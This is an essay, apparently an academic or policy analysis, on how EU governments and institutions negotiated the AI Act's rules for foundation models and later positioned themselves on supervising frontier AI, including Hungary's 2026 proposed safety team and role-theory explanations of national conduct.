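The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. In its negotiating mandate of 6 December 2022, the Council added provisions for general-purpose systems, which have many possible uses. *Council of EU* (2022) states that some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose ones, but only through a later implementing act, which would specify how they applied after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the mandate, so ministers chose to defer these details before they could see how quickly people would adopt such models.

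ChatGPT was already in wide use when Parliament wrote its position. In May 2023 two of its committees backed tailor-made rules for foundation models by 84 votes to 7, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament adopted its mandate on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The mandate contained specific transparency and safety provisions for foundation models, Mondaq reports. Parliament therefore wanted these duties in the law itself, while the Council's mandate still left them to a later act.

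Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and sought a compromise in which duties would increase with a model's potential impact. In early November, France and Germany asked negotiators to withdraw the proposed approach. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two countries argued that it would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, and Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, recalled that when he left the room he would have given the law at most a 10% chance.

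On 18 November 2023, France and Germany, now joined by Italy, circulated a non-paper titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. Its central claim is that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the law should regulate those rather than the technology itself. For foundation models, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

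The mandatory part was a model card, a document that developers would have to make available for each foundation model. It would describe the model's capabilities and limits and follow best practice among developers. The governments' examples of what to include were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming (adversarial testing). A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period if developers had repeatedly breached the transparency rules without correcting the problem, but only after an impact assessment.

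Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* calls the three governments' stance a U-turn. They had turned against the compromise that the presidency was negotiating for all 27 states. Their stance departed less from the Council's 2022 mandate, which had also kept detailed duties out of the law and made them depend on an impact assessment. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said on 15 November that leaving the matter to implementing acts might break the deadlock, but that Parliament did not want to delegate it.

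Voss rejected the non-paper as well. He objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover the transparency, cybersecurity and information duties Parliament was asking for, according to Meyer (2023) in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. The Commission then drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation model" and required the makers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. A technical meeting on 27 November still made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

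### What each side conceded

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after more than 37 hours of talks. The table compares the non-paper with the deal described in the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

| Issue | Non-paper, November 2023 | Deal, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the rules | Codes of conduct | Legal duties, with codes of practice as a way to comply |
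| Tiers | The same rules for all foundation models | Transparency duties for all, stricter duties for "high-impact" models |
| Documentation | A model card | Technical documentation and a summary of training content |
| Testing | Red-teaming results as one possible item on the card | Evaluation and adversarial testing of high-impact models |
| Fines | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
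| Supervisor | A governance body that could check the cards | The AI Office |

The three governments gave up the most on legal form. They had asked for self-regulation without initial sanctions and opposed a two-tier approach, but the deal contained binding duties, fines and two tiers. It also required risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for high-impact models, which went beyond the documentation and monitoring in the Commission's November compromise.

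Parliament's main concession was on scope. Its June position had placed safety duties on foundation models in general, while the deal reserved most of them for the high-impact tier and left smaller models with only the basic duties. It is less clear who conceded the codes of practice. In its press release, Parliament said its members had insisted on the codes as an interim measure until European standards were ready, but the three governments had asked for codes a few weeks earlier. Each institution wrote its release to claim success, so neither release is good evidence of who gave way.

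The Council gave up its plan to settle the details later through an implementing act. In return, member states kept some influence over how the rules would work. According to the Council, the AI Board has an important role in implementing the rules, including designing codes of practice for foundation models. This partly fits Moravcsik's last stage, in which governments delegate enforcement to a central body but try to keep some control over it.

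### How the objectors came to approve the deal

In January 2024, it was still uncertain whether the member states' ambassadors would approve the deal. France led the discontent, according to Briganti (2024) of the Italian news agency ANSA, and Italy and Germany backed its complaints about the rules on models. Austria also had reservations, but PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* attributes them to data protection. Austria's position mattered because France, Germany and Italy needed a fourth state to form a blocking minority.

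Germany moved first. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, dropped his opposition on 30 January, and only then could the government agree on a joint position, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024). Wissing belonged to the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business junior partner in the coalition. He said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies but gave no details, according to The Star's *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (2024).

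German support for the text made a block much less likely, because France would now have needed several more partners. The French government was also divided. The economy ministry disliked the text, the culture ministry wanted its protections for authors and other rightsholders, and the interior ministry was content with the exceptions for police. France eventually agreed to the text on strict conditions, including that the EU protect trade secrets and reconsider how it decides which models pose systemic risk.

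The ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, and the German economy ministry confirmed that all 27 states voted in favour (BMWK, 2024). A source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). Substantial changes to the text were therefore probably not what persuaded the objectors in January.

### Did France and Germany protect their own developers?

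The standard explanation of the dispute is that France and Germany were protecting their own companies. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. Governments protect promising domestic developers from costly EU rules.
2. France had such a developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.
3. Duties on foundation models would have cost these companies more than self-regulation.

France and Germany therefore had a reason to resist the duties, but showing that they acted for that reason requires separate evidence.

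There is good evidence for the premise about Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, which had funding from SAP and Bosch, two of the country's largest companies. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the company's lobbying. Meyer reports both facts but does not claim that they caused the governments' position. The stronger evidence for a causal link is that French and German negotiators themselves warned that Mistral would suffer, though a government might cite a popular start-up to defend a position it holds for other reasons.

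A wish to lower compliance costs does not easily explain why the three governments rejected a two-tier system outright in their non-paper. Such a system would have placed the heaviest duties on the largest developers, most of them American, and spared smaller European ones, so a government that only wanted to lower Mistral's costs should have welcomed it. According to the Reuters report *EU AI Act*, the three governments feared that customers would trust smaller European providers less if those providers followed looser rules. They may also have expected Mistral to grow into the upper tier. Either reason is compatible with protecting domestic developers, but would mean that the governments were looking well beyond the immediate cost of compliance.

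A wish to protect Mistral may explain why France fought so hard in November 2023, but it cannot explain why governments were cautious in the first place. In December 2022, the Council already preferred to leave duties on general-purpose AI for later, and Mistral did not exist until the following spring.

#### Italy had no comparable developer

Italy had no company as prominent as Mistral or Aleph Alpha in 2023, but it signed the same non-paper. This suggests that protecting such companies was not the only reason governments resisted duties on models.

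Some Italian interests could still explain its position. The non-paper proposed that codes of conduct follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, and Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency in January 2024. A larger role for the G7 would have given Italy more influence over the rules. Italy also had talks with Germany scheduled for the week after the non-paper, with AI on the agenda, and may have valued a joint position with the two largest member states for its own sake. The G7 presidency could also explain why Italy avoided a public fight in January, since blocking the EU's own law would have done little to help it reach agreement on AI as host.

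These explanations are plausible, but they rest on political and bargaining interests that became visible only afterwards. Italy's position does not follow from the industrial argument, and explaining each such exception by adding a new interest would make the argument untestable.

#### The German government disagreed with itself

"Germany" also refers to several ministries and, at the time, three governing parties. In November 2023, the Green-led economy ministry and the FDP-led digital ministry both defended the non-paper. Franziska Brantner of the economy ministry said it balanced AI's opportunities and risks. Wissing said Europe had to regulate applications instead of technology if it wanted to "play in the top AI league".

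By late January, Wissing's opposition was keeping the coalition from a joint position. German governments that cannot agree usually abstain in the Council, so one minister could in effect have turned Germany's vote into a no. Aleph Alpha's situation had hardly changed in those two months, so the company's interests cannot explain both the blockage and its end, and party politics must have played a part. The FDP combined support for business with a strong commitment to civil liberties, and Wissing's stated concerns were small companies and overlapping rules.

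Moravcsik's theory can accommodate domestic disagreement because it treats the national preference as the outcome of domestic politics. But the theory then can't predict Germany's position from its companies alone. One also needs to know which party holds which ministry and how far that party is prepared to press its position.

In the master's thesis *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, Haziyev (2025) doubts that France and Germany wanted the same thing. Haziyev describes France as favouring innovation and European champions, and Germany as more cautious, stressing legal clarity and accountability. He or she traces the difference partly to national institutions and to how each state sees itself. The thesis relies on legislative texts, strategies and public statements, which are better evidence of how governments justified their positions than of how they reached them. Still, the two governments could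 have signed a joint non-paper for different reasons.

#### All 27 states voted for the law

France, Germany, Italy and Austria together had enough votes to block the deal, but none of them voted against it. If France and Germany had believed that it would seriously harm their developers, at least one of them would probably have done so.

The best reply is that the deal already met their main concern. The threshold for the heavier duties, 10^25 operations, was high enough to spare most European developers. Mistral's first public model had about 7 billion parameters, and training it on even the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example would have used about a sixteenth of the threshold. Developers could also rely on a code of practice, which is more flexible than rules written into the law. The timetable resembled the non-paper's observation period, since the Commission could not fine developers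 in the first year of their duties.

This reply is convincing for Germany and less so for France. A high threshold protects a company only while it stays small, but France wanted a company that could compete with OpenAI. France's request to revisit the criteria for systemic risk suggests that it was still worried about Mistral's future after the deal. Kroet reports in *Commission sets up expert group for AI trade secrets, copyright questions* that France asked for more clarity about trade secrets shortly after the vote, which is consistent with having a domestic developer that would have to hand over technical documents. Germany asked instead how the Act related to other laws and what it meant for the police and border control.

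The unanimous vote is also weaker evidence of satisfaction with the law than it appears. Once Germany had changed its position, France could no longer count on blocking the law, and voting against it alone would have lost France goodwill that it needed for the implementation. France's vote shows only that it preferred joining the majority to losing in public.

The evidence supports a modest version of the interest argument. Concern for Mistral probably made France push harder and longer than it otherwise would have. Aleph Alpha gave Germany a similar motive, but coalition politics decided when Germany resisted and when it stopped. Italy's position needs a different explanation. The outcome only partly fits Moravcsik's bargaining stage. Three governments with almost half the EU's population got their way on scope and flexibility, but they lost on binding duties because Parliament could refuse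 to drop them.

### European developers and the Code of Practice

European developers had been the reason given for resisting binding rules, but the companies at the centre of the dispute later accepted the rules without much public resistance. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that Mistral and Aleph Alpha were among some 26 early signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The most visible refusal came from Meta, an American company, which said that the Code restricts innovation.

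The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three French companies (Mistral, LINAGORA and Pleias), two German (Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs) and three Italian (Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb) among the signatories as of September 2026. Italy therefore now has model developers with a stake in the rules, but this is weak evidence about 2023, when none of them had comparable political weight.

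Companies that signed the Code in 2025 did not necessarily want the duties, because they were choosing only how to comply with them. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Code is also fairly undemanding for most of them, because its safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

Germany had resisted duties on foundation models partly for Aleph Alpha's sake, but less than two years later the company no longer built the kind of model on which the strictest duties fall. It had moved from frontier models to AI products for businesses, including adapted versions of other companies' models. *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the company planned to sign the code's chapters on transparency and copyright but not the one on systemic risk.

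Aleph Alpha had even become a potential beneficiary of the transparency duties, which give companies that adapt someone else's model a right to some of the information they need about how it works. Its *A Signature and a Stance* praises the Code for transparency towards "downstream providers, modifiers and public authorities". A company blog is partly advertising, but the statement fits Aleph Alpha's new business.

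### Dependence on American models

Most of the frontier models that European companies use come from the United States, so strict oversight now burdens mainly foreign developers, while European users benefit from the information and tests. On industrial grounds alone, France and Germany should therefore have become more favourable to oversight since 2023. France has less reason to change than Germany, because it still has Mistral, while Aleph Alpha has changed course.

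Dependence can also discourage enforcement, because a government whose companies rely on an American model may hesitate to support a fine or withdrawal that would cut them off from it. In 2026 the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed how little leverage a customer has when it can neither build an equivalent nor compel the developer to cooperate.

The argument about dependence is not new either. Haziyev describes the wish to rely less on foreign technology as one of France's motives during the negotiations on the AI Act. *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, March 2024) found little evidence that the EU could achieve technological sovereignty, given its lack of large technology companies and investment. Private investment in AI in the United States had reached $47.4 billion in 2022. In 2023, French officials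 could use that gap to argue for lighter rules that would let European developers catch up. If those developers do not catch up, the gap becomes an argument for supervising American developers more closely.

There is little public evidence so far that either government has drawn this conclusion. Germany's most prominent demand in 2026 was for lighter rules on industrial AI, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz backed, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. A spokesperson for the German manufacturer Siemens said the reform had to end "double regulation". Wissing had promised to avoid double regulation when he dropped his opposition in January 2024 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The demand therefore goes back to the original settlement, so growing dependence on American models is unlikely to have caused it.

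The German evidence also concerns products, where national authorities hold most of the powers, so it shows little about what Germany wants the AI Office to do with frontier models. There is even less evidence from France. France asked in 2024 for a review of the criteria for systemic risk, but by late July 2026 the threshold had not changed. A clearer sign of change would be a French or German request for more AI Office evaluations, or for the staff to carry them out, because either would mean putting political effort into supervising companies that are mostly foreign.

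## How governments see their own role

National interests do not fully explain the 2023 dispute, especially why Italy signed the non-paper. Some political scientists would look for further explanation in national role conceptions, which are policymakers' views of the role their state should play and how it should act in that role. For example, a government that sees its country as a mediator may offer to host talks even if it gains little from them.

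### What a role conception is

The political scientist Kalevi Holsti introduced the term "national role conception" in *National Role Conceptions in the Study of Foreign Policy* (1970). He studied speeches and other statements made by the leaders of 71 states from 1965 to 1967 and sorted the roles they claimed into 17 types, such as regional leader, bridge and faithful ally. The average government claimed between four and five roles. This weakens explanations of a government's conduct based on its roles, because an analyst with five roles to choose from will usually find one that fits.

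Holsti distinguished a government's view of its own role from what other states expect of it and from what it does. For example, Ireland holds the Council presidency in the second half of 2026, and other governments expect it to chair meetings neutrally. Whether Irish ministers see their country as a natural mediator and whether their officials chair neutrally are separate questions.

Lisbeth Aggestam applied the idea to European foreign policy in *A European Foreign Policy?* (2004), a study of Britain, France and Germany after the Cold War. She describes a role conception as a set of norms and ideas about the purpose of the state, which policymakers use much like a road map. It simplifies a confusing situation and makes some options look obvious, while policymakers hardly consider others.

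Sebastian Harnisch puts more weight on what other states expect. In *Role Theory in International Relations* (2011), which he edited with Cornelia Frank and Hanns Maull, a role is a social position that depends on both a state's own expectations and those of its partners. For example, a state cannot act as a mediator if the parties do not want one. A government that wants a new role therefore has to persuade others to accept it, and some of its actions may be hard to explain except as part of that effort.

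A government's role is easy to confuse with its interests, identity and strategy. The Netherlands has an interest in the sales of ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to produce advanced chips. Its identity includes seeing itself as a trading nation that depends on international law. Its role is how Dutch policymakers think a country with that identity should act towards others, for example by hosting courts and negotiations. A strategy is a plan for reaching a particular goal, for example by holding a series of summits on military AI. A summit can serve both an interest and a role, so it is hard to infer a government's motive from its conduct.

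### When a role explains anything

A government's view of its own role explains its conduct only when that view predicts something that its material stakes do not. An analyst can test this by first working out what the government stands to gain or lose, and what it would do if only that mattered. The analyst then makes a second prediction based on the role, preferably using statements the government made before it acted. If the two predictions agree, the analyst cannot tell from the government's conduct which explanation is right.

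Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a government would write a certain letter with a probability of 80% if it followed its role, and also 80% if it followed its interests alone. The letter then doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. If the probability under interests alone were only 20%, the letter would multiply the odds in favour of the role by 80 ÷ 20 = 4. Nobody can measure such probabilities for a ministry, but the example shows that an action is stronger evidence of the role when interests alone would be less likely to produce it.

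When a country's interests and its view of its own role predict the same outcome, the test attributes the outcome to interests, even though the role may well have mattered. The test is biased this way because outsiders can check which companies a country has, but they know its self-image mostly from what its ministers choose to say.

### Six governments compared

The table applies the test to six governments, with one official statement and one action for each.

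| Government | Official statement | Action | Interests predict | The role predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 December 2026: Europe should help create a framework for AI safety | Hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025 | Light rules for Mistral, investment in France | As a convener, France hosts talks and claims a say over models built elsewhere |
| Germany | 1 December 2026: Europe must catch up in advanced models | Pressed for lighter rules on industrial AI in 2026 | Relief for manufacturers | As a partner that acts through common rules, Germany defends the AI Act |
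| Ireland | 13 November 2026: Europe must balance regulation and innovation | Hosted the EU leaders' first talks on AI | Caution towards the American companies based there | As a broker, Ireland keeps talks going and its own views in the background |
| Netherlands | January 2024: government vision of responsible generative AI | Co-hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023 | Protection of ASML, money for computing | As a home of international law, it promotes rules even where it has little to gain |
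| Estonia | 1 December 2026: new AI risks need a global understanding | Asked with Finland for EU measures on serious AI incidents in November 2026 | Shared defences against cyberattacks | As a digital pioneer, Estonia proposes ways to govern the technology |
| Hungary | 13 October 2026: Hungary should shape the future, not follow | Proposed an EU safety team that could stop a model | Support for oversight, but good terms with American developers | As a shaper, Hungary takes the lead |

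Germany's interests explain its position better than its view of its own role does. *Germany as a Civilian Power?* (Harnisch and Maull, 2001) describes the country as a state that prefers to act with partners and through law. In 2026, however, Germany asked for exceptions to the common rules that its manufacturers wanted, whereas a civilian power would be expected to defend those rules. The statement by its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, in UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* is also about Europe's industrial position. The role might explain why Germany wants to catch up in AI jointly with others. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a plan by France, Germany and the Commission for a well-funded non-profit AI initiative, with a launch in early 2026. But training frontier models is so expensive that sharing the cost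 is in Germany's interest anyway.

France's motives are harder to judge. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the view that AI safety is a matter for other regions and not for Europe. If she only wanted to spare Mistral from regulation, she would have little reason to ask for a safety framework. But such a framework would mostly burden Mistral's American competitors, and a summit in Paris attracts investors. France's industrial interests explain its conduct almost as well as the role of convener does.

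Ireland's conduct in late 2026 mainly reflects its duties as holder of the EU presidency. Any country in that role would have hosted meetings and spoken of balance, as the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, did. European Council President António Costa set the main subject of the Dublin talks, naming Europe's dependence on the United States and China in his letter of invitation, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Ireland would probably have picked something else, given its stake in American investment. Its own position will be easier to judge from January 2027, when it no longer has to be neutral.

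Estonia's interests and its view of its own role lead to almost identical predictions. A small, highly digitised state next to Russia needs help against cyberattacks, so it has strong material reasons to want EU measures for serious incidents. The letter mentioned in Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* also calls for investment in European frontier models and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced ones. Estonia may well see itself as a digital pioneer, as journalists often describe it, but its interests are enough to explain the letter.

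The Dutch case best supports the idea that a government's view of its own role shapes its policy. The Netherlands promoted rules for AI in weapons, although its earnings from chip equipment and its spending on AI computing gave it little reason to. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a report for the Dutch foreign ministry, calls the country a governance leader in this field. It adds that the Netherlands could become a hub for the legal governance of AI because The Hague is home to the International Court of Justice and the Permanent Court of Arbitration. This advice comes from outside the government, so it is evidence of what others expect of the Netherlands, not of the government's own view. The Dutch effort also concerned military AI, which the AI Act does not cover, so it is uncertain whether the same role would lead the Netherlands to push for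 stricter supervision of frontier models.

### Hungary's proposed safety team

Hungary's government unexpectedly proposed stronger EU powers in October 2026, in a non-paper meant to start an international discussion on regulating AI more effectively. Its most far-reaching idea is a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. According to a description by Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, published by the Hungarian news site 444, the experts could join while a developer is still building and testing a model. They could assess the risks and, if necessary, intervene, even by slowing or stopping the development of a model they judge too risky.

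Besides the team, the paper proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană, which relies on Politico. It also proposed independent evaluators whom the authorities would vet and security-clear in advance. According to Newsbomb, developers of frontier models would have to accept these evaluators in their laboratories.

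FAST would go well beyond the AI Act, which gives neither the AI Office nor the Commission an express power to halt a training run. The EU could probably enforce such a power abroad only by threatening to close its market or by signing an agreement with the United States. Tanács seems to be aware of this, since on 1 December he called for the EU to initiate an international agreement and said that developers' voluntary commitments were not enough.

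#### What Hungary's interests predict

Hungary's stake in AI is that of a user worried about attacks. *Hungary and AI* (2025) estimates AI-related public investment at €4.65 billion, though three projects account for 98% of the funding its researchers could document. Infostart's *AI* (2026) reports that the new government has promised a further €500 million for the EU's AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, to give Hungary access to the most advanced capacity. Tanács has also warned that advanced models in the wrong hands could be used to attack outdated infrastructure on a much larger scale. The government should therefore welcome European oversight that it could not afford by itself.

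The same government also wants the American developers to help the Hungarian state use their models. On 4 September 2026, Tanács told journalists that officials had contacted the companies behind the leading models about this. He expected difficult negotiations. Qubit's *Lehet, hogy jobbat tenne az emberiségnek, ha lassítanánk a szuperintelligenciáért folyó versenyt* (2026) quotes him as saying that foreigners saw Hungary as a place where Russian secret services had come and gone as they pleased for 16 years. About a month later, Hungary proposed giving EU experts the power to stop these companies' models.

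Hungary's interests make its support for stricter oversight predictable, but not its decision to lead. It could have let a larger state make the proposal, benefited from the result and stayed on good terms with the developers. Its risk was perhaps small. Tanács pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay shortly before the ministers met on 1 December in which he proposed bringing outside experts into development and testing. Anthropic, at least, is unlikely to punish Hungary for a similar idea, although it may react differently to a power to stop a model.

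#### No domestic frontier developer

Hungary has no frontier developer that could lobby against the team, so the proposal was politically easy to make. It also fits the rest of Hungary's conduct. In July, Tanács welcomed the first amendment of the AI Act, according to Oláh (2026) in *Elfogadták az uniós MI-szabályozás első módosítását*. That amendment delayed duties for high-risk systems. It makes sense for a country that buys its models to favor lighter duties on AI products at home and stricter supervision of models from abroad.

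The lack of a frontier developer cannot explain why Hungary's current government put forward the October paper when it did. Almost every member state lacks one, but only Hungary proposed FAST. Hungary also lacked one before its change of government in 2026.

#### A new government's standing in Brussels

Péter Magyar replaced Viktor Orbán as Hungary's prime minister in the spring of 2026, after years of conflict between the country and the EU institutions. About two months later, the Commission praised his government's "intensive" reform efforts in its annual report on the rule of law, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն հայտարարում է, որ Հունգարիայում օրենքի գերակայությունը ցույց է տալիս «արմատական փոփոխություն»* (2026). Hungary had decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, and Magyar had closed an office that Orbán's government had set up to investigate supposed foreign agents.

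Hungary's government has reasons to keep this going. The Commission wants to tie payments from the next EU budget more closely to the rule of law. Hungary also plans a science and technology office in Brussels to represent its interests. Origo's *Baka András figyelmeztetett* (2026) reports that Hungary's president, András Baka, who took office in August, has made reliable EU membership one of his main aims. A constructive proposal would help Hungary look like a partner again, since the subject worried many governments that autumn.

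There is some evidence against this explanation. Magyar has promised to reject EU migration quotas and challenge the fines, according to the Turkish outlet Harici, so his government does not try to please Brussels on everything. It may cooperate where this loses few votes at home, and AI oversight probably loses none. This is a reasonable defence of the explanation, but it makes the explanation hard to refute, because any refusal to cooperate could be attributed to fear of losing votes.

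By early November, the Commission still counted Hungary among six states that had not chosen a national authority under the AI Act, although the deadline had passed in August 2025. Naming one would have been a quick way to improve Hungary's standing in Brussels, if that was the aim. The government inherited part of the delay, and reorganising ministries after an election takes time. Still, it has proposed a new EU body without meeting a basic duty under the existing law, which invites the suspicion that it prefers more visible work.

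#### Hungary as a shaper

Qubit's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) quotes Tanács as writing on 13 October 2026 that Hungary should be a shaper and not a follower in the future that AI brings. This sentence is the evidence for how Hungary sees its role. He argued that AI could give a smaller country scientific abilities that only the world's leading institutions used to have. A government that believes this would be expected to make proposals without waiting for larger states, as Hungary did.

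But Tanács wrote that sentence in the same month as the paper, so it may describe a decision the government had already made. In December 2025 the previous government's AI commissioner, László Palkovics, also ranked Hungary among the leaders in AI regulation because it was creating two new authorities for the AI Act, according to Economx's *Bejelentette a kormány*. Eleven months later the Commission did not count the designation of either authority as complete. If both governments claimed a leading role and only one proposed a safety team, the claim cannot explain the difference.

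It is also unclear how far the government as a whole sees itself in this role. Before the leaders' meeting in Dublin, Magyar spoke about competitiveness, calling AI a great opportunity and challenge and saying that Europe lagged badly behind, according to Vallach in *Magyar v Dubline*. The idea of slowing down comes from Tanács, who had said at the press briefing on 4 September that Europe should stay out of the race for superintelligence and that humanity might be better off if countries held back a little. This idea may reflect one minister's conviction about the technology more than how the country sees itself.

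#### Which explanation fits best

Of the three explanations, the wish for standing is the most convincing because only it explains the timing and Hungary's choice to lead. The lack of a domestic developer explains why nobody at home obstructed it. Tanács's views probably explain why the paper proposed a power to stop models rather than another expert group. The role adds little to these explanations. The evidence for all of them is circumstantial, though, and an official who worked on the paper might explain it differently.

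Harnisch would object that standing and role are not really rival explanations, because a government that wants to be a reliable member has to get others to treat it as one, and it does that by making proposals. The two motives could still lead to different behaviour later. A government that only sought recognition should lose interest once it has received it or once the proposal becomes a burden, while one that saw itself as a shaper should persist. Tanács repeated the proposal on 1 December, after the leaders had left Dublin without adopting anything like it, which is mild evidence of persistence. It would be better evidence if Hungary committed money, for instance by offering to pay for some of the experts, or refused to drop the idea in return for a deal with an American developer.

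### The Commission as a global rule-maker

The Commission is not a government, but it also has a view of its own role. It tends to see the EU as the place that writes technology rules the rest of the world then follows. This view reflects an older idea about the EU. Ian Manners argued in *Normative Power Europe* (2002) that the EU's influence lies less in force or money than in its ability to define what counts as normal.

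*Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values* (Coletti, Ducci and Moro) examines 20 official EU documents on AI from 2018 onwards and distinguishes two broad stories the EU tells about itself. In one, the EU defends democracy and individual rights, and AI appears mainly as a threat. In the other, the EU is a frontrunner in regulation, and AI is an opportunity for its member states. Both define the EU by contrast with the United States and China. In 2018, for example, the Commission wrote that AI was less a race to win or lose than a chance to develop the technology in a human-centred way.

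Digital sovereignty connects the two stories. In the research that Coletti and colleagues review, the term covers public control over infrastructure, competitive domestic industries and the protection of citizens and their rights. They focus on protecting citizens because the EU tends to emphasize this in its own account. Their method suits the study of how the EU describes itself, but it cannot show whether the EU acts accordingly, and they deliberately leave out how EU bodies put these stories into practice.

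By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards technology that Europe does not have. The EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities, and that opaque, foreign-led processes often determine who gets access. It treats knowledge of these capabilities and access to them as a matter of sovereignty. In the same month the AI Office published advice from more than 100 experts on competitiveness, sovereignty and security, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026) describes a Commission programme to help Europe develop highly capable models as well as govern them, an aim at odds with the 2018 remark about not being in a race.

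This shift is a problem for the role explanation. If a self-image guided the Commission, it should have stayed fairly stable as circumstances changed. Instead, the Commission redefined sovereignty at about the time dependence on American models became a serious worry, so its self-image may have changed to fit its interests.

The Commission's conduct as a rule-maker also has a simpler explanation. Giandomenico Majone argued in *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe* (1994) that an institution with a small budget expands its influence through regulation, since companies and national administrations bear most of the cost. Writing rules therefore serves both the Commission's self-image and its power. The two diverge only when enforcing a rule would hurt the Commission itself, as a heavy fine on an American developer during trade talks would. A Commission guided by its self-image would impose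 the fine if the law called for it, while one guided by its material interests would hesitate.

By late November 2026, the Commission's record was short but suggested hesitation, since its only publicly known action was asking developers for information. Staffing provides a little more evidence. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, fewer than a third of the Office's staff worked on AI safety shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

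### Whether role statements are only cheap talk

Ministers may choose role statements after the fact to make a decision sound principled. The table doesn't refute this, because none of its six statements clearly came before the action beside it. France hosted its summit almost two years before Le Hénanff's remark, and Estonia wrote its letter before its minister spoke in Brussels. Tanács's comments of 4 September came before the Hungarian paper, but they are about the race for superintelligence and don't address Hungary's place in the EU. The role column is therefore weak as a set of predictions. A proper test of role theory would record the roles of the 27 governments now and compare them with what happens in 2027.

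The statements may still be informative. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a message can be informative when sender and receiver want similar things, and that it becomes vaguer as their aims diverge. The aims of ministers in the Council partly overlap. They want an agreement, so they have a reason to say roughly where they stand, but they may also exaggerate because each wants it on their own terms.

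A government's statements can also constrain it later. Frank Schimmelfennig argued in *The Community Trap* (2001) that this happened with the EU's eastern enlargement. Western governments had spoken for decades of uniting all of democratic Europe, so when the new democracies applied, several governments that expected to lose from enlargement found it embarrassing to refuse. On this view, others can hold a government to its statements whether or not it meant them.

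In November 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the governments that had missed the deadline for naming an AI authority, mitk.am reports. He made the request just before the leaders met in Dublin, and argued that they should stop blaming the EU for falling behind in AI while they missed their own deadlines. Hungary is one of the governments that missed the deadline. If the Commission opens a case, Tanács will have to explain why Hungary has not yet decided who should inspect chatbots, even though it wants EU experts to be able to stop a frontier model.

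## How far member states agree on supervising frontier models

Hungary has proposed a safety team but has no AI authority, which shows that a government's practice can differ from its statements. Whether the 27 governments agree on supervising frontier models therefore depends on whether one looks at their statements, the law, or what their administrations do.

### How to measure convergence

*Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) defines convergence as an increase over time in the similarity of policies across countries. Researchers measure it in several ways, two of which suit the EU. Sigma-convergence is a fall in the variation between countries, usually measured by the standard deviation. Delta-convergence is a fall in countries' average distance from a common model, such as an EU law.

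The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose three governments score 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale of how strictly they supervise AI, and the common model scores 10. Their standard deviation is about 1.6, and their average distance from the model is 4. If all three later score 4, the standard deviation falls to 0 because their scores are identical, but their average distance from the model rises to 6.

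Both measures need at least two observations, because positions from a single month can show how far governments agree at that point but not whether they have converged.

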